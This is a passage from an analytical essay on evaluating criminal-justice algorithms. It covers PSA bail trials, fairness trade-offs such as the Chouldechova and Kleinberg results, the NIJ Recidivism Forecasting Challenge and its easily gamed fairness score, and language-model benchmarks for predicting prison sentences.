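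| | Dane County, no PSA | Dane County, PSA | Utah, no PSA | Utah, PSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cash bail | 74.8% | 74.4% | 18.3% | 23.6% |
| New criminal activity within two years | 28.0% | 27.3% | about 16% | about 17% |

In Dane County the PSA made almost no difference to bail decisions or to what defendants did afterwards. But the trial was fairly small, with a margin of error for bail decisions of about 4 percentage points in either direction. Imai and colleagues found some signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men with high scores. They call this evidence suggestive, and some differences will appear by chance when several subgroups are compared.

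In Utah, judges ordered release without cash bail 5.3 percentage points more often when they had the PSA, a difference much too large to be due to chance. The difference in new criminal activity was small enough to be due to chance. New criminal activity also cannot occur while someone is in jail, so a tool that gets more people released gives police more time to arrest them. A rise in arrests therefore would not show that judges had become worse at choosing whom to release.

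*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) reports that when the PSA and the judge disagreed in Dane County, the PSA's recommendation was usually harsher. In 20.7% of the cases decided without the PSA, the judge ordered a signature bond where the PSA would have recommended cash bail. In Utah, by contrast, the judges were harsher than the tool. Among people for whom the tool recommended release, judges imposed cash bail on about 80% when they had not seen the recommendation and about 72% when they had.

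Dane County's judge held a hearing, at which lawyers could describe a defendant's job or family, while Utah's judges decided from paper files alone. The researchers could therefore obtain almost everything the Utah judges had seen, including the arresting officer's sworn account. This eases the problem of selective labels, because the judges had little information that the researchers lacked. The Utah study left out people whose out-of-state records the software could not read. Some people also stayed in jail even though the judge did not require cash bail, for instance because immigration authorities wanted to hold them.

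### Judges and defenders who did not use the tool

A tool can also fail because its intended users ignore it. Pennsylvania has had a Sentence Risk Assessment Instrument since July 2020. It adds up points for factors such as age and past convictions, then sorts people into low, typical and high risk. Pruss interviewed 15 criminal court judges, three probation officers and four current or former staff of the state's sentencing commission, among others. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the instrument, and some called it "useless" or "a waste of time". The commission's early analysis found that the instrument had no effect on sentencing.

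Pruss attributes this to how the courts and the commission were organised. Distrust of algorithms does not explain it, since even judges who strongly supported risk assessment criticised the tool. After years of public objections, the commission had removed the most disputed features, including the display of the score. Judges now see a small box that says "Additional Information" if the person is low or high risk, and "NA" otherwise. The message is meant to prompt them to order a report on the person's background, but each county already has its own habits about when to order one. In a summary published by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, Pruss adds that none of the judges interviewed wanted to change their habits. The commission also informed judges poorly about the tool.

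In 2019, before the launch, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University audited the instrument's accuracy and fairness. They recommended a higher cutoff for the high-risk category and advised against using its scale for violent crime, and the commission did both. The audit may well have improved the predictions, but its projections assumed that judges would follow the tool every time, so it could not show that hardly anyone would use it.

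The interviews have limits. Pruss contacted 86 judges, and only 17% agreed to take part. Judges familiar with risk assessment were probably more likely to accept, and people do not always describe their own behaviour accurately. But the commission's finding of no effect makes it less likely that the sample was misleading on the main point.

Lawyers may not use a tool even when they have asked for it. In *Barriers to Adopting Predictive Algorithms*, Abrams, Collopy and colleagues (2026) describe a field experiment in which they gave public defenders software that predicts sentences. The defenders had expressed strong interest beforehand, and in tests the software predicted sentences more accurately than they did. But they used it so little that the researchers could not measure whether it affected sentencing.

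In interviews, some defenders said they distrusted an algorithm that lacked information they had. Others saw too little benefit to change how they worked, and the software's design raised ethical questions that reduced their trust. At least in this setting, accuracy and early enthusiasm were not enough to get defenders to try the software, so the experiment cannot show what would happen if they used it.

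### Evidence that tools can help

Other results are more favourable. A meta-analysis of 22 studies, covering more than 1.4 million adolescents and adults accused or convicted of a crime, found that adopting risk assessment tools was associated with fewer restrictive placements, such as jail (odds ratio 0.63), and less reoffending (odds ratio 0.85). For example, these ratios would correspond to a fall in detention from 50% to about 39% and a fall in reoffending from 20% to about 17.5%.

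However, when the researchers removed studies with a high risk of bias, neither result was statistically significant. They rated the strength of the evidence on placements as low and found too little research on racial disparities to draw a conclusion. The apparent benefits could be due to weak study designs, although the better studies do not rule out an effect. Pretrial research is also inconsistent. *Pretrial Decision-Making Matrices* cites one study that found no effect on pretrial misconduct and others that found small increases in nonviolent rearrests.

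The strongest favourable evidence comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2026) reports a randomised trial of 4,681 cases in which teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. They investigated roughly 30%. For a random selection of families, the teams could look up a score from 1 to 20 that estimated the chance that the agency would place a child in foster care within two years. They were free to ignore it, but they consulted the tool in at least 73% of the decisions where it was available.

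Hospital admissions for injuries were 21% lower among children when teams had access to the algorithm for their cases. The teams investigated more of the children who were being harmed and fewer of those in better health, without investigating more families overall or more children with high scores. Their notes suggest that the score, by summarising a family's history, freed them to consider recent changes in the home.

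This result is more convincing because Grimon and Mills measured success with independent hospital records. Foster care placement is the agency's own decision, so a benchmark that used it as the right answer would give a model a higher score for reproducing the agency's habits. In this trial, a tool trained on a doubtful label seems to have improved an outcome that people care about.

Grimon and Mills also estimate that workers with the algorithm did better than the algorithm would have done alone. That comparison is less certain, because legal and practical constraints ruled out a test in which the algorithm made the decisions. The trial also provides little evidence about racial equity. Gaps in harm between groups of children roughly halved, but these changes were not statistically significant, and only 4% of the children were Black.

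### Measuring the effect directly

The evidence supports the third premise. Nobody could have predicted from an instrument's accuracy that Kentucky's release rate would rise by 4 points instead of 37, or that Virginia's sex offenders would get shorter sentences. In the child protection trial, a forecast based on the scores would have been wrong in the other direction, by assuming that any benefit had to come from investigating the children with the highest scores.

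Researchers have measured how these tools affect court decisions. Judges and lawyers have discretion over how they use a score, so researchers cannot infer a tool's effect in court from its score alone. Testing the tool in a trial avoids that inference by comparing decisions made with and without the tool. The trial needs only a fair comparison between groups and outcomes worth measuring. If the outcome is rearrest, the problems with arrest records remain.

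As with the New York text messages, researchers can use the trial data to compare several options. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* uses the Dane County data to compare the judge alone, the judge with the PSA and the PSA alone. *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation* (2021) uses data from the same trial to design new scoring and recommendation rules. These comparisons are more informative than a ranking on the COMPAS dataset because the data include a real judge's decisions with and without the tool. But to evaluate a new rule, researchers still have to make assumptions about how the judge would have responded to advice they never received.

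### Carrying a result to another court

The result of one trial may not apply to a different court. Grimon and Mills point out that the Dane County trial evaluated only one judge, who decided both groups of cases. The judge's experience with the PSA in the even-numbered cases may have influenced decisions in the odd-numbered ones, which would make the tool's effect look smaller than it was. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses the Dane County data to simulate judges who respond to the score in different ways, to examine how much the estimated effect depends on the judge.

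A rough calculation helps to explain why the two PSA trials had different results:

change in decisions ≈ share of cases where judge and tool disagree × share of those where the judge gives way

In 52.7% of all cases in Utah, judges without the PSA imposed cash bail when the tool would have recommended release. With the PSA, judges followed the tool in about one in ten such disagreements, which produces a change of about 5 percentage points, close to the observed result. In Dane County, the tool was harsher than the judge in 20.7% of cases. If the judge there had also followed the tool in one in ten disagreements, cash bail would have become at most 2 points more common, and a trial with a margin of error of 4 points would probably have missed the increase. Both trials are therefore consistent with judges following the tool in about one in ten disagreements.

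A county could make a similar estimate before it adopts the PSA. Suppose its judges currently impose cash bail on only 10% of the people whom the tool would recommend releasing. If they dropped cash bail in the same share of these disagreements as Utah's judges did, that figure would fall to 9%, a much smaller change than Utah's fall from 80% to 72%. The county would need its own records to measure how often its judges disagree with the tool, and it would have to guess how they would respond to its recommendations.

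Judges' incentives may affect that response. Stevenson and Doleac note that Kentucky's trial judges face elections and that Virginia's depend on the legislature for reappointment. They contrast both states with New Jersey, where governors who supported reform appoint the judges, and where the jail population fell sharply after a bail reform that included risk assessment. The way New Jersey chooses judges may have contributed to the fall, but the state changed much more than its risk tool, so the comparison cannot show how much either contributed.

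Stevenson and Doleac expect judges elsewhere to be reluctant to jail young people too, which would limit the effect of any instrument that weighs youth heavily. The child protection result may depend more on its setting. The workers had information that the algorithm lacked, and they discussed each case as a group, whereas a judge usually decides alone. Grimon and Mills found that the tool improved equity more in larger teams.

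An effect can also fade in the court where it was first measured, as it did in Kentucky. A county that already calculates the PSA could check for this by withholding the score from judges in odd-numbered cases for a while, as Dane County did. It could repeat the trial when new judges arrive or the bail rules change. In a small county, a trial might take years, since even 1,890 cases left a margin of error of 4 points.

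## The values built into tasks, thresholds and fairness measures

Before a county runs a trial of a risk tool, someone has to decide which outcomes would count as success. Bao and colleagues' fourth premise is that benchmark designers make the same kind of decision when they choose a task and a metric, and so settle questions that people disagree about. A thought experiment can separate this premise from the problems with arrest records.

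### A county with perfect records

A researcher who could make every label in a dataset true would still have to choose what the labels record. This would be the case even if the researcher knew who committed every offence in a county, why each defendant missed a hearing, and what the people in its jail would have done if a judge had released them.

Suppose one defendant has a 30% chance of shoplifting before trial, and another has a 5% chance of committing a serious assault. The first defendant is the greater risk if the label is "any offence", but the second is if the label is "any violent offence". The researcher could weight offences by seriousness, but the second defendant would then rank higher only if one assault counted for more than six shopliftings, and the researcher can't get that weight from crime records.

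The county must also decide how much risk justifies jail. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a cutoff from two quantities:

detain if risk ≥ cost of detaining a person ÷ value of preventing a crime

If preventing a crime matters twice as much as avoiding a detention, the cutoff for detaining someone is a 50% chance of crime. If it matters ten times as much, the cutoff is 10%. Jurisdictions have used "high risk" for predicted chances of rearrest from 10% to 42%. A court that detained people at 10% would be treating preventing a rearrest as ten times as important as avoiding a detention, while a court that used 42% would be treating it as about 2.4 times as important. Some people would reject the calculation altogether, because they think a court should not jail an unconvicted person for what that person might do.

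At sentencing, people also disagree about what punishment is for. Each aim requires different information about the case.

| Aim | What a court would need to know |
|---|---|
| Incapacitation (preventing crime by confining people) | Which offences the person would commit if free |
| Desert (punishing in proportion to the wrong) | How serious the offence was and how far the person was to blame |
| Rehabilitation (helping people to stop offending) | How much a programme would change the person's later conduct |
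| Deterrence (discouraging other people) | How potential offenders respond to the sentence |

Suppose a court must sentence a 19-year-old who stole a phone and has a 60% chance of stealing again, and a 60-year-old who killed a relative for an inheritance and has a 1% chance of reoffending. A court that cared only about preventing the most offences would confine the thief and release the killer, whereas one that cared only about what offenders deserve would give the killer a far longer sentence and have no use for a forecast. If officials use a benchmark of reoffending forecasts to choose a sentencing tool, they have largely chosen incapacitation as the aim of sentencing. Virginia's judges apparently combined aims, since they were more lenient towards young people than the risk scores implied.

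Fewer aims compete before trial, because a court cannot punish a defendant it has not yet convicted. Even there, the meaning of a score depends on its use. Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, points out that some agencies use risk scores to decide who receives help. The PCRA, a federal instrument for people under supervision after conviction, has this purpose. A mistaken high score then gives someone a service they did not need, but at a bail hearing it could put them in jail.

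### Why two measures of fairness conflict

Even with perfect records of past conduct, forecasts would contain mistakes, and the county would still have to decide how to compare those mistakes across groups. In the invented example below, an instrument gives every released person in two groups a high or a low score. In both groups, 70% of people with high scores offend and 30% of people with low scores do, so the scores are calibrated.

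| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People released | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| People who offend (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 400 (40%) |
| People with a high score | 500 | 250 |
| Of these, people who offend | 350 (70%) | 175 (70%) |
| High scores among those who do not offend (false positive rate) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 75 of 600 (12.5%) |
| Low scores among those who offend (false negative rate) | 150 of 500 (30%) | 225 of 400 (56%) |

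A person in Group A who would never offend is more than twice as likely to receive a high score as a similar person in Group B. This gap arises because more people in Group A have high scores, even though every score is accurate and nobody has treated the groups differently.

Chouldechova expresses the relationship in a formula:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

Here FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, p is the base rate, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high-scoring people who offend. If the PPV is 70% and the FNR is 30% in both groups, the formula gives an FPR of 30% for Group A and 20% for Group B. When base rates differ, an imperfect instrument with equal predictive values must have unequal false positive rates, unequal false negative rates or both.

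This explains much of the dispute over COMPAS. ProPublica objected to the unequal error rates. Northpointe replied that police rearrested people with medium or high scores at similar rates whatever their race. In the data that Chouldechova used, police rearrested 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants. Combined with ProPublica's error rates, these figures imply that police rearrested about 62% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants with medium or high scores. ProPublica and Northpointe both described the data correctly. *This Thing Called Fairness* (Mulligan, Kroll and colleagues, 2019) attributes part of the dispute to people using the word "fairness" without saying how they were assessing it.

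### What the theorem rules out

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that are probabilities, without any cutoff. They consider three conditions:

- Calibration within groups: among people in each group with a given score, the share who have the outcome equals the score.
- Balance for the negative class: people who do not have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.
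- Balance for the positive class: people who have the outcome receive the same average score in both groups.

They show that all three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. *Beyond Incompatibility* contains a short proof. Let x be the average score of people who do not offend and y the average score of people who do. If balance holds, x and y are the same in both groups. Calibration requires the average score in each group to equal its base rate p:

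(1 − p)x + py = p

Base rates of 50% and 40% give the equations 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 0.4. Their only solution is x = 0 and y = 1, so everyone who will offend has a score of 100% and everyone else has a score of 0%.

The exception for equal base rates is of limited use. A county with equal base rates can always meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, but that score does not distinguish between defendants, and a more informative instrument may still fail the conditions. Relaxing the conditions slightly helps little, because Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan prove that scores can nearly meet all three only if prediction is nearly perfect or base rates are nearly equal. The result also applies to scores that people assign without an algorithm.

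The theorem allows some calibrated instruments to have equal error rates across groups, because calibration does not guarantee equal predictive values at a cutoff. Chouldechova wrote in 2016 that it does, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a later version of the paper, corrects this. Suppose an instrument gives 400 people in Group A a score of 75% and the other 600 a score of 33%, while 360 people in Group B receive 67% and the other 640 receive 25%. If all these scores are accurate and the cutoff is 50%, both groups have a false positive rate of 20% and a false negative rate of 40%.

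*A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness* (Reich and Vijaykumar, 2020) works out when calibrated scores can produce equal error rates across groups and presents a method for finding the most accurate such scores. Applied to COMPAS, the method removed the gap in error rates while keeping the scores calibrated. But whether the error rates are equal depends on the cutoff. In one example, a court that raised its cutoff from 50% to 70% would classify 400 people in Group A as high risk and nobody in Group B.

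### Whether all the measures deserve equal weight

One response to these results is that choosing a measure is a political decision, because different measures protect different people. Defendants who would not offend have reason to care about false positives, possible victims about false negatives, and judges about whether a score means the same thing for every group. Chouldechova calls fairness "a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one" and shows how unequal error rates can lead to unequal punishment. If a court added 60 days in jail for anyone with a medium or high COMPAS score, Black defendants who would not be rearrested would serve 13 more days on average than white defendants who would not be rearrested, because their false positive rates are 45% and 23% respectively.

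Corbett-Davies and Goel disagree that the measures are equally good. They argue that even accurate scores should be expected to produce different error rates when risk is distributed differently in each group. To equalise the rates, a court must usually treat equally risky people differently. In the first table, it could raise Group B's false positive rate to 30% by detaining 150 low-scoring people in that group while releasing everyone in Group A with the same scores. This would equalise the false positive rates by jailing more people, and it would help nobody in Group A.

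False positive rates also depend on whom police bring to court. If officers in the example arrested 500 more people from Group A for trivial offences, and all of them had low scores and never reoffended, the group's false positive rate would fall from 30% to 15%, but the 150 people who wrongly received high scores would be no better off.

*People are not coins* (2022) describes a thought experiment that leads the philosopher Brian Hedden to a similar conclusion. Everyone receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and a forecaster simply reads the labels. This seems perfectly fair. People then go into two rooms, which stand for social groups. If the mix of labels differs between the rooms, the forecasts violate 10 of the 11 statistical measures of fairness that Hedden considers, all except calibration. Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness.

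The argument shows that unequal error rates can occur without unfairness, but not that they are harmless in a court. *People are not coins* argues that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. Predicting arrests differs from predicting coin flips because police and governments influence a person's chance of arrest, while nobody is responsible for a coin's bias. A gap in error rates may therefore be a reason to investigate how the groups' risks came to differ, even if changing the scores would be the wrong remedy.

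Calibration also has weaknesses. In the first table, an instrument could give everyone in Group A a score of 50% and everyone in Group B a score of 40%. Both scores would be calibrated, and a court with a cutoff of 45% would jail all of Group A and none of Group B. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare this kind of strategy to redlining, in which a bank refuses loans to creditworthy people because of their neighbourhood.

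A score can also be calibrated by race but not by sex. COMPAS scores are roughly calibrated by race, but Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women in Broward County with a score of 7 were rearrested less than 50% of the time and men with that score more than 60% of the time. A judge who read a 7 the same way for everyone would overestimate the risk for women. *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024) rejects the common view that calibration has a special moral status because it gives a score the same meaning in every group. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) argues that a lack of calibration is unfair in some cases but not in others.

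Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend estimating each person's risk as accurately as possible and applying one cutoff to everyone. This is reasonable, but it is a moral choice. It usually rests on the assumption that a wrongful detention does the same harm whoever suffers it, which they acknowledge may be false. If jailing Black defendants does more damage to families and neighbourhoods, for example, a county might have grounds for different cutoffs. Some measures are poor guides to justice, but people need a view about justice to identify them. The fourth premise therefore holds even if Corbett-Davies and Goel are right about error rates.

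### What fairness costs

Critics often say that fairness constraints reduce public safety because they make courts depart from the order of predicted risk. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai reply, perhaps correctly, that researchers have used the wrong outcome to measure this loss of safety.

Two neighbourhoods each have 1,000 defendants. In both, half of the defendants have a 60% chance of offending and the other half a 20% chance. Police arrest half of offenders in the first neighbourhood and a tenth in the second. A model trained on arrests therefore gives the four groups these scores:

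| Group of 500 | Offenders | Arrests | Predicted chance of arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood, riskier half | 300 | 150 | 30% |
| First neighbourhood, safer half | 100 | 50 | 10% |
| Second neighbourhood, riskier half | 300 | 30 | 6% |
| Second neighbourhood, safer half | 100 | 10 | 2% |

If a court detains the 1,000 people with the highest scores, it detains everyone from the first neighbourhood, who account for 200 future arrests. Under a rule requiring equal detention rates, the court would detain the riskier half of each neighbourhood, who account for 180. The benchmark would show a 10% loss, but the number of offenders in detention would rise from 400 to 600.

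The result depends on arrest rates that differ fivefold between places with equal crime. If the first neighbourhood really had more crime, the equal-rates rule could let more offenders go free. Without reliable data on who commits crimes, neither side can measure the rule's true downside. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai give good reason to doubt existing estimates, but they do not establish that the rule has no downside, particularly as their own test appears to use rearrests.

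They also use causal methods to separate the racial bias already in the COMPAS data from the bias that a model adds, and conclude that common models make the bias worse. If so, a developer could reduce the bias by changing the model. In the county with perfect records, though, the argument about biased labels would no longer apply. Any departure from ranking people by their true risk would allow some additional crime, and the county would have to decide whether the gain in equality was worth it.

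### The Recidivism Forecasting Challenge

In 2021 the National Institute of Justice (NIJ), the research arm of the US Department of Justice, ran a public contest to forecast which people on parole would be arrested again. Unlike ProPublica's files, the contest data came with a task and a fairness measure that officials had chosen. According to *Challenge Accepted?* (Jegede, Gerchick and colleagues, 2023), the prizes totalled $723,000 and the data covered 25,835 people released from Georgia prisons between 2013 and 2015.

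*The NIJ Recidivism Forecasting Challenge* (White, Applegarth and colleagues, 2022) describes a contest in which entrants trained models on 18,028 records with outcomes and forecast the outcomes of another 7,807 people. The label was an arrest for any new felony or misdemeanour. The three rounds covered the first, second and third years after release, and NIJ removed people from the test data once they had been arrested. NIJ also left out everyone the state had not recorded as Black or white, to protect the privacy of people in small groups.

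NIJ measured accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome (1 for an arrest, 0 for none). Lower scores are better. A forecast of 30% contributes 0.49 if police arrest the person and 0.09 if they do not, and giving everyone a 50% chance produces a score of 0.25. In the first year, the best entry for men scored 0.190. A simple model that gave each man the average arrest rate for men of his race and age group scored 0.210, so the winning team reduced the error by about 10%.

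For the fairness prizes, NIJ used a second formula, in which higher scores are better:

score = (1 − Brier score) × (1 − |FPR for Black people − FPR for white people|)

To calculate false positive rates, NIJ counted every forecast of at least 50% as a prediction of arrest. It chose to measure false positives because a person wrongly labelled high risk may receive excessive supervision, which research has linked to worse outcomes. Jegede and colleagues found no stated reason for the 50% cutoff.

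That cutoff was far above the base rate. Mohler and Porter (2021), in *A note on the multiplicative fairness score*, calculated that about 30% of the people in the training data were arrested in the first year, so even a good model would put few people above 50%. They tested several ways to improve the fairness score, including methods designed to balance false positives between groups. Simply lowering every forecast of 50% or more to 49.99% worked as well or better. The model then predicted that nobody would be arrested, so both false positive rates fell to zero and the penalty disappeared.

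The trick works because it reduces accuracy only slightly. If a person's true chance of arrest is 60%, lowering the forecast to 49.99% adds about 0.01 to the expected squared error. If one person in ten had such a forecast, the overall Brier score would rise by 0.001. By comparison, a gap of two percentage points between false positive rates would reduce a fairness score of 0.81 to about 0.79.

Capping the forecasts does not make them fairer in any useful sense. A parole agency that used a cutoff of 30% would classify the same people as high risk with or without the cap, so any racial gap at that cutoff would remain. White and colleagues report a clearer example, although they do not describe it as a fault. One of their simple comparison models gave every Black person a 31.0% chance of arrest in the first year and every white person a 28.2% chance. Its forecasts depended only on race, but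 it received no fairness penalty because both numbers were below 50%.

Mohler and Porter entered the contest as part of the team PASDA, which capped its forecasts only for women. In the official results from the National Institute of Justice, the team placed first, third and second for fairness in the three rounds for women, but never reached the top five for men. A second team, MCHawks, used the same approach and placed in four of the six fairness categories. Wheeler, a member of MCHawks, writes in *New paper* that they biased the results "to say no one was high risk".

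In the official scores, the penalty kept the most accurate entry for women in the first year out of the top five for fairness. That entry, from a team called CrimeFree, had a Brier score of 0.1538, so without a penalty its fairness score would have been 0.8462, above PASDA's winning 0.8446. The lowest score in the top five was 0.841, so CrimeFree's penalty must have been at least 0.6 percentage points. Only about 260 Black women in the test data were not arrested that year, so two false positives among them, with none among white women, would have produced a penalty that large.

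In the first round, four of the five fairness winners for men still received a penalty, though their average penalty was less than a tenth of a percentage point. Jegede and colleagues report that six winning papers criticised the cutoff for producing almost no false positives, and one of these called the penalty "not very meaningful in preventing racial bias". With a lower cutoff, avoiding the penalty by lowering forecasts would have added more error. Lowering an accurate 60% forecast to just below a 30% cutoff would add about 0.09 to the expected squared error, nine times as much as with the 50% cutoff.

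The task had problems that a different cutoff would not have fixed. Jegede and colleagues object that the label gave an arrest for trespass the same weight as one for assault. The inputs also included each person's existing supervision level, and closer supervision gives officers more opportunities to discover violations. In the later rounds, some inputs may have revealed the outcome the models were meant to predict. For example, a large number of drug tests could show that someone had stayed on parole for a long time without being arrested. One winning team advised against relying on any of the contest's models.

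NIJ later accepted some of these criticisms. In *A Synthesis of the 2021 NIJ Forecasting Challenge Winning Reports*, White, Rief and colleagues (2025) acknowledge that the contest used narrow definitions of fairness and accuracy, and that some inputs may have been indirectly linked to the outcome. They found no practical difference between the winning scores and observed that simple models performed about as well as complex ones. They also say that some entries became fairer with little loss of accuracy, but the contest's fairness scores are weak evidence for this because the penalty was so easy to avoid.

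### Stating the values openly

A defender of benchmarks can accept the fourth premise and still argue that stated values are better than hidden ones. A judge who works without a tool also weighs preventing crime against protecting liberty, but nobody can see how much weight the judge gives to each. Corbett-Davies and Goel recommend writing out the benefits and drawbacks of each decision. Mulligan and colleagues want shared tools for analysing fairness, partly so that the public can see which political questions a technical choice has settled.

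Researchers have built tools to help people choose between fairness measures. *A fairness scale for real-time recidivism forecasts* gives practitioners a short list of fairness definitions and the assumptions behind each. The method in *Beyond Incompatibility* lets a decision-maker set weights for calibration and the two balance conditions, then adjusts the scores accordingly. It cannot satisfy all three conditions fully, and it assumes that the labels are true, but a court or legislature could at least debate the weights.

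The NIJ contest supports the reply in one respect, because publishing the formula let entrants find its weakness and explain it to others. A secret scoring rule would have been much harder to criticise. But the contest also shows that a formula may not reward the value its designers state. NIJ said it wanted to protect people from being wrongly labelled high risk, but it gave prizes to teams that labelled nobody high risk at a cutoff no agency had to use.

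Anyone who makes this reply concedes that a leaderboard is not neutral. A ranking holds only for people who accept its label, cutoff and fairness measure, and someone must have the authority to make those choices. Jegede and colleagues found no indication that NIJ had consulted the people on parole whose records it used. Openness also helps only with values that the benchmark can include, and a court cannot work out how much punishment the 60-year-old killer deserves from reoffending forecasts, however they are weighted.

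When a value can be expressed as a number, designers could publish results for several choices of that number. Mohler and Porter suggest comparing models across a range of cutoffs, and designers could do the same with the seriousness of offences. People who think an assault is as bad as ten shopliftings, or as bad as twenty, would agree on which of the two defendants described at the start poses the greater risk. Someone who thinks it is only as bad as three would disagree with them, and the published results would show why.

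## Past sentences as the right answers for language models

Courts cannot determine how long a sentence should be from forecasts of reoffending, but other benchmarks seem to address that question directly. They treat the sentences judges imposed in past cases as the right answers, and test whether a language model can reach the same sentence from the facts of the case. These labels avoid one problem with arrest records, which miss many crimes, because a judgment fully records what the court ordered. The value of a model's agreement with a judge is less clear.

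### From the facts of a case to a prison term

Researchers call the task legal judgment prediction. It usually involves finding the articles of law that apply, naming the charge and predicting the prison term. Much of the research uses Chinese cases, because the Supreme People's Court of China has published a huge number of judgments. The largest dataset, CAIL2018, contains 2.6 million criminal cases. In a 2018 competition, systems scored above 95% on articles and charges, but prison terms remained difficult to predict.

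Chen, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Charge-Based Prison Term Prediction with Deep Gating Network*, built a dataset of 238,749 cases to improve the prediction of prison terms. The model receives the charges and the prosecution's account of the case, and the label is the number of months the court imposed for each charge. In one case, a man got into a conflict in a bar and bit an officer at the police station. The court gave him 12 months each for creating disturbances and obstructing public affairs. To predict a total term, the researchers average the longest predicted term and the sum of all the predicted terms. Correct predictions for both charges would therefore give a predicted total of 18 months.

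Researchers can measure a model's error in predicting a sentence in months or as a share of the term. A six-month error is 50% of a one-year sentence but only 5% of a ten-year sentence. Chen, Cai and colleagues use relative measures, one of which counts a prediction as correct if it is within 20% of the recorded term. Under this rule, a two-year error on a ten-year sentence counts as correct, while a three-month error on a one-year sentence counts as wrong. Their model matched the exact term for 9% of charges and came within 20% for 43%.

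More recent systems divide prison terms into ten intervals, such as six to nine months, and count how often the model picks the right one. *Multi-Source Retrieval and Reasoning for Legal Sentencing Prediction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model to search statutes, legal books, past judgments and local sentencing guidelines before proposing a sentence. During training, the model received most of its reward for choosing the interval that contained the judge's sentence, and the rest for identifying relevant factors, such as a confession.

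In one example, a man in Hunan province defrauded a victim of 50,000 yuan by pretending to own timber. National law sets a prison term of three to ten years when the amount is "huge", and Hunan's guidelines put 50,000 yuan in that category. The man confessed, repaid the money and obtained the victim's forgiveness, and the judge gave him three years. The new system found the local threshold and predicted three years, while an older system missed it and suggested one to two years.

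The table shows accuracy on CAIL2018 and on CJO22, a smaller set of 1,698 cases that the researchers used only for testing.

| Method | CAIL2018 | CJO22 |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier based on word frequencies | 42.1% | 33.2% |
| Large general language model (235 billion parameters), no additional training | 38.1% | 37.3% |
| The 2026 system (8 billion parameters) | 46.2% | 44.3% |

On CAIL2018, the new system was only four percentage points more accurate than a method that counts words. It did best on common sentence lengths. With the ten intervals weighted equally, it placed only 32% of cases correctly on average. A larger model might do better, as the researchers expect.

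The benchmark excludes cases that ended in a death sentence, life imprisonment or no prison term, and cases with several charges. It therefore cannot test whether a model can identify when prison is unnecessary, and whether to imprison someone may be the most important decision in a minor case.

### Imitation, consistency and correctness

A high score on such a benchmark is direct evidence that the model reproduces what judges did in similar cases. Different tests are needed to show that the model is consistent or that it sentences correctly, though people may take a high score as evidence of either.

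A model is consistent if it treats like cases alike. Researchers can check this by changing a legally irrelevant detail, such as the defendant's surname, and seeing whether the predicted sentence changes. Measuring accuracy is a poor substitute because a model that accurately imitates inconsistent judges will be inconsistent too. A model can also be consistent but usually inaccurate, for example if it predicts six months for every defendant.

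Inconsistency also limits how accurate any model can be. Suppose half of all identical thefts get six months and the other half get nine, depending on which judge hears the case. A model that sees only the facts can match at most 50% of the sentences. If it were also told which judge heard each case, it could match 100%, but its sentences would then depend on the judge's identity, which should not matter.

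To show that a model sentences correctly, researchers would need a standard other than the judge's sentence, and they would need to examine how the model reached its answer. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications*, point out that a model can reach a legally correct result through invalid reasoning. They want evaluators to examine the outcome, the reasoning and constraints such as fairness, because a model that passes on the first two may still discriminate.

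Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024), in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, makes the stronger objection that even a system that perfectly predicted a good judge's decisions would not be a desirable judge, because its predictions would come from correlations in legal texts, such as patterns of syntax. The objection matters most if a defendant is entitled to a decision made for legal reasons, and less when a court uses a prediction only to notice that a sentence is unusual.

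### When the fairer model scores worse

*Equality before the Law* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2021) describes two thefts in different regions of China, each of a phone worth 4,000 yuan. One thief was sentenced to six months in prison and the other to nine. A hypothetical benchmark could contain 1,000 such thefts, half from a region where the sentence is always six months and half from one where it is always nine. A model that predicted each region's usual sentence would have an error of zero. A model that predicted seven and a half months for every theft would have an average error of 1.5 months, and only half of its predictions would be within 20% of the recorded sentence. The model that treats equal thefts equally would therefore rank below the one that preserves the disparity.

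Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in real data. They trained a separate model, or "virtual judge", on cases from each of seven regions and gave all seven models the same cases. They measured disagreement as the spread of the predicted sentences, which is zero when all the virtual judges predict the same sentence. They then tried two ways of reducing the disagreement. In the adversarial method, a second network predicts the region from the model's internal representation of the case, and training changes that representation until the predictions fail. In the shared method, all the virtual judges use a representation trained on cases from every region. The table shows the results for theft, using the model from the disputed 2019 paper.

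| Training method | Disagreement between virtual judges | Average error in months |
|---|---|---|
| Separate | 0.376 | 6.74 |
| Adversarial | 0.128 | 7.40 |
| Shared | 0.056 | 5.18 |

The adversarial method increased the error in all eight comparisons, which covered four types of model and two offences. In the worst case, the average error rose from 8.1 to 12.5 months. Wang and colleagues explain that the method removes regional features that help predict sentences when regions sentence differently.

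The shared method seems to avoid this trade-off, since it reduced disagreement in all eight comparisons and error in six. This is partly because separate models trained on limited data disagree by chance. When Wang and colleagues split theft cases from one region into seven random groups, the disagreement was still 0.262.

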